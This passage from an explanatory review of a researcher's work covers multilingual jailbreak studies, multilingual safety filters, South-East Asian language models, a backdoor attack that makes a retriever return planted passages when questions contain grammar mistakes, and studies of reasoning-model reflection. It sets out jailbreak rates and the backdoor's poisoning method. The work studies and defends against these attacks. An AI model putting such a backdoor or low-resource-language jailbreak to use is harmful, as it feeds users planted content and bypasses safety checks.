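Results for languages outside MultiJail are also fairly encouraging. In *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) translated MultiJail prompts into Afrikaans, Swahili, Xhosa and Zulu and tested them on seven commercial models. Only DeepSeek gave harmful answers more than 10% of the time (13.0% in Swahili and 17.4% in Zulu), though the test used just 47 prompts. Longer conversations were still effective at getting harmful answers, but in English as well as in the African languages.

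Marx and Dunaiski's results for Swahili don't show a dramatic improvement on Deng's, and DeepSeek did worse than ChatGPT had in 2023. They present their result as a huge improvement because they compare it with the 83.49% that Deng reported for ChatGPT in Swahili. That figure is for prompts with the malicious instruction, which Marx and Dunaiski didn't use. The right comparison is 7.94%, the figure for prompts without it.

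Later research on models' internal workings fits Deng's explanation for the gap, that models learn to refuse mostly in English. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found that harmful prompts in low-resource languages were only weakly connected to the internal patterns that models use to recognise harm in English. This evidence is a correlation, so it doesn't prove that the weak connection causes the unsafe answers.

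Safety research still concentrates on English. In *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (2025), Yong, Ermis and colleagues surveyed nearly 300 papers from the main language-processing conferences and workshops. For 2024 they counted 118 safety papers on English alone and 35 that covered any other language. They also looked at 24 top-ranked models with published technical reports. Twenty supported many languages, but only five of the reports described safety training and testing in more than one language.

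The survey also recommends that developers report a model's worst language as well as its average. In an earlier study it cites, ChatGPT had a better average safety score than Google's PaLM 2 but a lower score in its worst language, Bengali. The same advice applies to Deng's results, where ChatGPT's unsafe rate averaged 10.19% but reached 28.25% in Bengali.

### Later defences

Self-Defence was an early defence of its kind, and researchers have since developed several others. *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists it alongside methods that fine-tune a model on human preferences in several languages, use a high-resource language as a bridge to the others, or train the model to represent the same request similarly in every language. All of these methods work on the protected model itself, so a developer has to apply them again to each new model.

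Jiang and colleagues instead built a separate detector that checks prompts before they reach the model. They trained it on 3,471 harmless and jailbreak prompts in 11 languages. Its F1 score was 98.5% overall and 97.1% in languages that were not in its training data. Deng and colleagues did not test Self-Defence on languages left out of its training. But the detector looks for jailbreak prompts, so its scores are more relevant to Deng's intentional scenario than to someone who asks a harmful question in Bengali without a jailbreak prompt.

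Other filters cover far more languages. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), PolyGuard's developers report coverage of 17 languages and Qwen3Guard's report 119, but much of the training data for such filters is machine-translated English safety data. Independent tests have been less encouraging. In a 2026 test on hate speech in South-East Asian languages, accuracy was lowest in Tagalog, and the models often missed implied hatred.

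## Later work on regional models, retrieval security and reasoning

### Models for under-served languages

SeaLLM-v2 came from the Alibaba team that Deng had joined. It gave fewer unsafe answers than ChatGPT and GPT-4 in three South-East Asian languages. It belongs to a family of open models that Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *SeaLLMs*, two months after the jailbreak study. Deng is thirteenth of the 17 authors on that paper, seventh of 12 on the paper about the third version, and third of 11 on the paper about Babel, a later model for 25 languages. None of the three papers describes Deng's part in the work.

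The team wanted to make LLMs more useful and cheaper to run in the region's languages. An LLM processes text in short pieces called tokens, and a vocabulary designed around English splits other scripts into far more of them. ChatGPT needed almost 16 times as many tokens for Khmer text as for the same text in English. This raised the cost and used up much of the model's limited input length. For the first two versions of SeaLLMs, the researchers added words and parts of words from regional languages to the vocabulary, which cut the Khmer token count to under three times the English one. They started from existing English-centred models and continued pre-training them on text in English, Chinese and eight South-East Asian languages.

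Nguyen and colleagues collected safety examples by hand for each country, covering topics that are culturally or legally sensitive there. They argued that English safety data often omits such topics or even conflicts with a country's needs, and cited Deng's study. In the last stage of training, the model compared pairs of its own answers using criteria written by people, and the researchers trained it towards the ones it selected. Using GPT-4 as the judge could have cost up to 17 times as much for some scripts as for English. This stage was meant to make the model a better general assistant, so it is hard to tell how much it added to safety.

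Deng and colleagues then ran SeaLLM-v2 on MultiJail, without any malicious instruction. The table compares its results with those of the OpenAI models in five of the ten languages.

| Language | SeaLLM-v2, unsafe | SeaLLM-v2, invalid | ChatGPT, unsafe | GPT-4, unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | 2.86% | 1.59% | 7.94% | 4.76% |
| Thai | 4.44% | 1.90% | 18.10% | 5.08% |
| Javanese | 6.03% | 12.38% | 8.57% | 11.43% |
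| Bengali | 26.03% | 59.37% | 28.25% | 12.70% |
| Swahili | 30.48% | 64.13% | 7.94% | 6.35% |

The Thai and Vietnamese results are good evidence for training a model on safety in the languages its users speak, because the model also gave very few invalid answers. The jailbreak study also counted Javanese as a language SeaLLM-v2 supported, but Nguyen and colleagues list it among those they had not covered. Some of the protection in Javanese may have carried over from the related languages Indonesian and Malay. Little carried over to Bengali or Swahili, where most answers were invalid and more than a quarter were unsafe.

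The third version, which Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2025) describe in *SeaLLMs 3*, added Javanese and Tamil. The team started from Alibaba's Qwen2 and trained only the neurons that seemed to handle each language, which earlier research had estimated at about 0.1% of a model's parameters. They trained a separate copy for each language and then merged the copies. They left the English and Chinese neurons unchanged to avoid making the model worse in those languages. Other South-East Asian models instead continued pre-training more broadly, in two cases on 200 billion and 500 billion tokens, according to *OpenSeal* (2026).

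The safety examples for SeaLLMs 3 covered both general moral principles and matters specific to each country. The researchers also trained the model to decline questions about things that don't exist. It averaged an F1 score of 81.7 on a test of this ability in five languages, compared with 57.6 for the next best model.

On MultiJail, SeaLLMs 3 gave safe answers to an average of 79.7% of the prompts in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Thai and Javanese, compared with 71.3% for the standard chat version of Qwen2. The biggest gain was in Javanese, from 43.8% to 60.0%, which was still far below the 88.9% in English. These rates aren't comparable with the earlier ones for SeaLLM-v2, because GPT-4o graded the answers this time instead of GPT-4. Under GPT-4, the older model had scored 98.73% in English.

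MultiJail also can't show whether the country-specific training worked, because its prompts are translations of English ones. The team's own test, SeaBench, includes safety questions that native speakers wrote about local matters, but the paper combines the results with those for nine other kinds of task. In *SEA-SafeguardBench*, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues similarly criticize multilingual safety tests in general, arguing that machine-translated English prompts miss local nuances, such as culturally sensitive political speech, and that people from the region should write the questions.

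The team presented Babel on the SeaLLMs project page as a way of extending the work to more languages. In *Babel*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) chose the 25 languages with the most speakers, which together reach over 90% of the world's population. To give the model more capacity, they copied some layers of Qwen2.5, added a little random noise, and inserted the copies among the layers in the second half of the network. This lowered the larger model's score on a knowledge test from 79.5 to 72.8, whereas putting the same layers at the end of the network lowered it to 5.2. They then trained the enlarged model on all the languages to recover the lost ability, and afterwards increased the share of text in low-resource languages.

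The smaller Babel model scored 37.8 on mathematics problems in low-resource languages, up from 25.5 for the Qwen2.5 model it was based on. The larger model's chat version averaged 74.4 over six tests, just behind GPT-4o's 75.1. Babel supports all ten MultiJail languages, so Deng's test would have suited it well, but the paper describes no safety training or safety test. The chat models may have learned some refusals from the ChatGPT conversations in their fine-tuning data. The omission is still surprising because three of the jailbreak study's four authors also co-wrote the Babel paper.

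### A tampered search component

Many AI systems use retrieval-augmented generation. A program called a retriever searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the user's question, and an LLM uses those passages to write its answer. This lets the system use information that was not in the LLM's training data, but anyone who can control what the retriever returns has some influence over the answer.

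In *Whispers in Grammars*, Long, Deng and colleagues (2024) studied how an attacker could use a backdoor to control which passages a retriever returns. A backdoor is behaviour secretly trained into a model that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. Here the triggers were ordinary grammar mistakes, such as a wrong verb form. The tampered retriever worked normally when a question was grammatically correct, but a question with mistakes tended to bring up passages that the attacker had planted in the collection.

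The kind of retriever they attacked turns questions and passages into lists of numbers and returns the passages whose numbers best match the question's. It is trained on pairs of questions and correct passages. The researchers tampered with some of those pairs, which taught the retriever to treat grammar mistakes as a sign that a question and a passage belonged together.

They tested the attack on five sets of questions, with 10,000 planted passages in a collection of 21 million. For questions without mistakes, the tampered retriever found the right passage about as often as a normal one, and a planted passage reached the top 50 results for 2% to 6% of questions. For questions with mistakes, a planted passage reached the top 50 for 31% to 74% of questions and the top five for 9% to 52%. The top five matter because an LLM often gets only the first few results.

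An attacker would need a good deal of access to do this. In the main test, the researchers altered a fifth of the retriever's training examples and added passages to the collection. Most of the planted passages were just Wikipedia text with mistakes added, so the experiments measured what the retriever returned and did not show how often an LLM would repeat a planted falsehood.

Such an attack would probably most affect people writing in a second language, since they tend to make more grammar mistakes. As in the unintentional scenario of the jailbreak study, they would get worse answers without trying to trick the system. The experiments covered only English, and Long and colleagues planned to extend them to other languages.

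Searching the collection for suspicious passages did little to stop the attack. Earlier attacks had used unnatural text that a language model could easily pick out, but passages with a few grammar mistakes looked much like the rest of the collection. Paraphrasing the user's question worked far better because it tends to correct the mistakes that trigger the attack. In one of the study's tests, planted passages reached the top 50 for 15.26% of the questions with mistakes before paraphrasing and 1.33% after.

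Long and colleagues nevertheless called paraphrasing impractical, because developers would have to set it up in advance and it might change the meaning of a question. Deng is more hopeful in the thesis abstract and recommends building paraphrasing or grammar correction into retrieval systems. The test result favours Deng's view. Developers have to set up most defences in advance, and they can check whether rewording makes ordinary searches worse. However, paraphrasing would not stop a trigger that survives rewording, such as a person's or company's name.

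Long and Deng are joint first authors. According to the thesis, Long had the idea of attacking retrievers with a backdoor, wrote the code that generates grammar mistakes and drafted the paper. Deng wrote the code for altering the training data and the document collection, trained the retriever, tested how much each part of the method mattered, built the defences and revised the draft. When Deng signed the thesis, the paper was under review for the 2025 ACL conference. It has had several titles since its first release in February 2024.

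### The argument of the thesis

Two of the four papers in the thesis are about sentiment and two are about safety. Deng connects them by arguing that a system that is good at recognizing emotion is also easier to misuse. Someone could use its ability to detect subtle emotional cues to produce deceptive text, and a compromised system could manipulate its users' emotions. This is plausible, but none of the four papers tests it. The jailbreak study, for example, did not examine whether models better at sentiment analysis also gave more unsafe answers.

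Much more evidence supports Deng's other main argument, that safety measures must account for differences in language and context. Both safety studies found that a system that behaved well on standard English could behave badly when people wrote differently, whether in Bengali or in English with a wrong verb form.

Self-Defence dealt with this by adding training examples in more languages. But no set of examples can cover every language, dialect and way of phrasing a request, so Deng proposes adjusting a model's internal representations instead. These are lists of numbers that the model computes as it processes text, and texts with similar meanings tend to have similar numbers. If a harmful request in Bengali produced much the same numbers as its English translation, the model should apply the refusals it learned in English to the Bengali request, even without Bengali safety examples.

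*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* later gave this idea some support by reporting a weak internal link between languages, the kind of gap an adjustment would need to close. However, the method requires access to the model's internals, so outside researchers could not apply it to ChatGPT. It could also make a model refuse harmless requests or do worse at ordinary tasks, much as Self-Defence lowered ChatGPT's usefulness.

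### Reasoning models

In 2025 Deng turned to reasoning models, which are LLMs that write out a long series of steps before answering. Interest in them had surged that January, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model without publishing everything needed to reproduce it. Many groups then tried to reproduce it, and *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), on which Deng is second of 11 authors, surveys their attempts. The two main methods it covers are fine-tuning a model on worked solutions and reinforcement learning that rewards the model whenever an automatic check finds its answer correct.

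MiroMind used both methods for its own open mathematics models, released that July with the paper *MiroMind-M1* (2025). Deng is fifth of its 18 authors. The researchers fine-tuned the smaller model on mathematics problems with solutions from DeepSeek-R1 and then used reinforcement learning. They built the larger one by applying reinforcement learning to a model that DeepSeek had already trained on R1's solutions.

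Reasoning models often reach an answer and then go on checking it or trying other approaches. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, found that this reflection rarely catches mistakes, although many researchers had assumed that was how models caught them. They collected 3,427 solutions to mathematics problems from each of eight models and had another LLM mark every point at which a solution reached a possible answer. People who checked a sample judged 94% of these marks correct. The researchers counted everything after the first possible answer as reflection.

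In over 90% of cases, reflection confirmed the answer the model already had. It turned a wrong answer into a right one less than 2% of the time for most models. Reflection used 16.8% to 47.8% of all tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, where reflection might have been more useful.

Yet models trained on solutions with a lot of reflection do better, and Kang and colleagues investigated why. They took solutions that reached the correct answer many times and made six versions of each, cut off at the first through sixth occurrence of that answer. They fine-tuned two small models on each version, keeping the total text the same. The models trained on the longest solutions were 4.05 points more accurate than those trained on the shortest, even though they had seen about half as many problems. Almost all of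 the gain, 3.75 points, came from getting the first answer right more often.

Raising the share of training examples that showed successful self-correction from none to all hardly changed the chance that a model would fix a wrong answer. Reinforcement learning had a similar effect to training on longer solutions. It improved the first answers of the smaller MiroMind-M1 model by 7.7 points, while the contribution of reflection grew by only 0.1. Kang and colleagues suggest that long solutions help because they show several ways of approaching the same problem, but did not test this directly.

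They also tried to save computing power by stopping the reflection early. One small model detected the first possible answer, and another predicted from the question alone whether more reflection was likely to help. With both in place, the reasoning model Qwen3-8B used 24.5% fewer tokens, and its average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 81.8%. It gave about a fifth more wrong answers, which may be acceptable for a cheap service. On the hardest set of problems, a 2025 mathematics competition, accuracy fell by five percentage points.

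All of these tests used mathematics problems whose answers a program could check, so reflection may be more useful in other kinds of work. As of May 2026, *First Try Matters*, from October 2025, was the most recent of the eight papers on Deng's Hugging Face profile.
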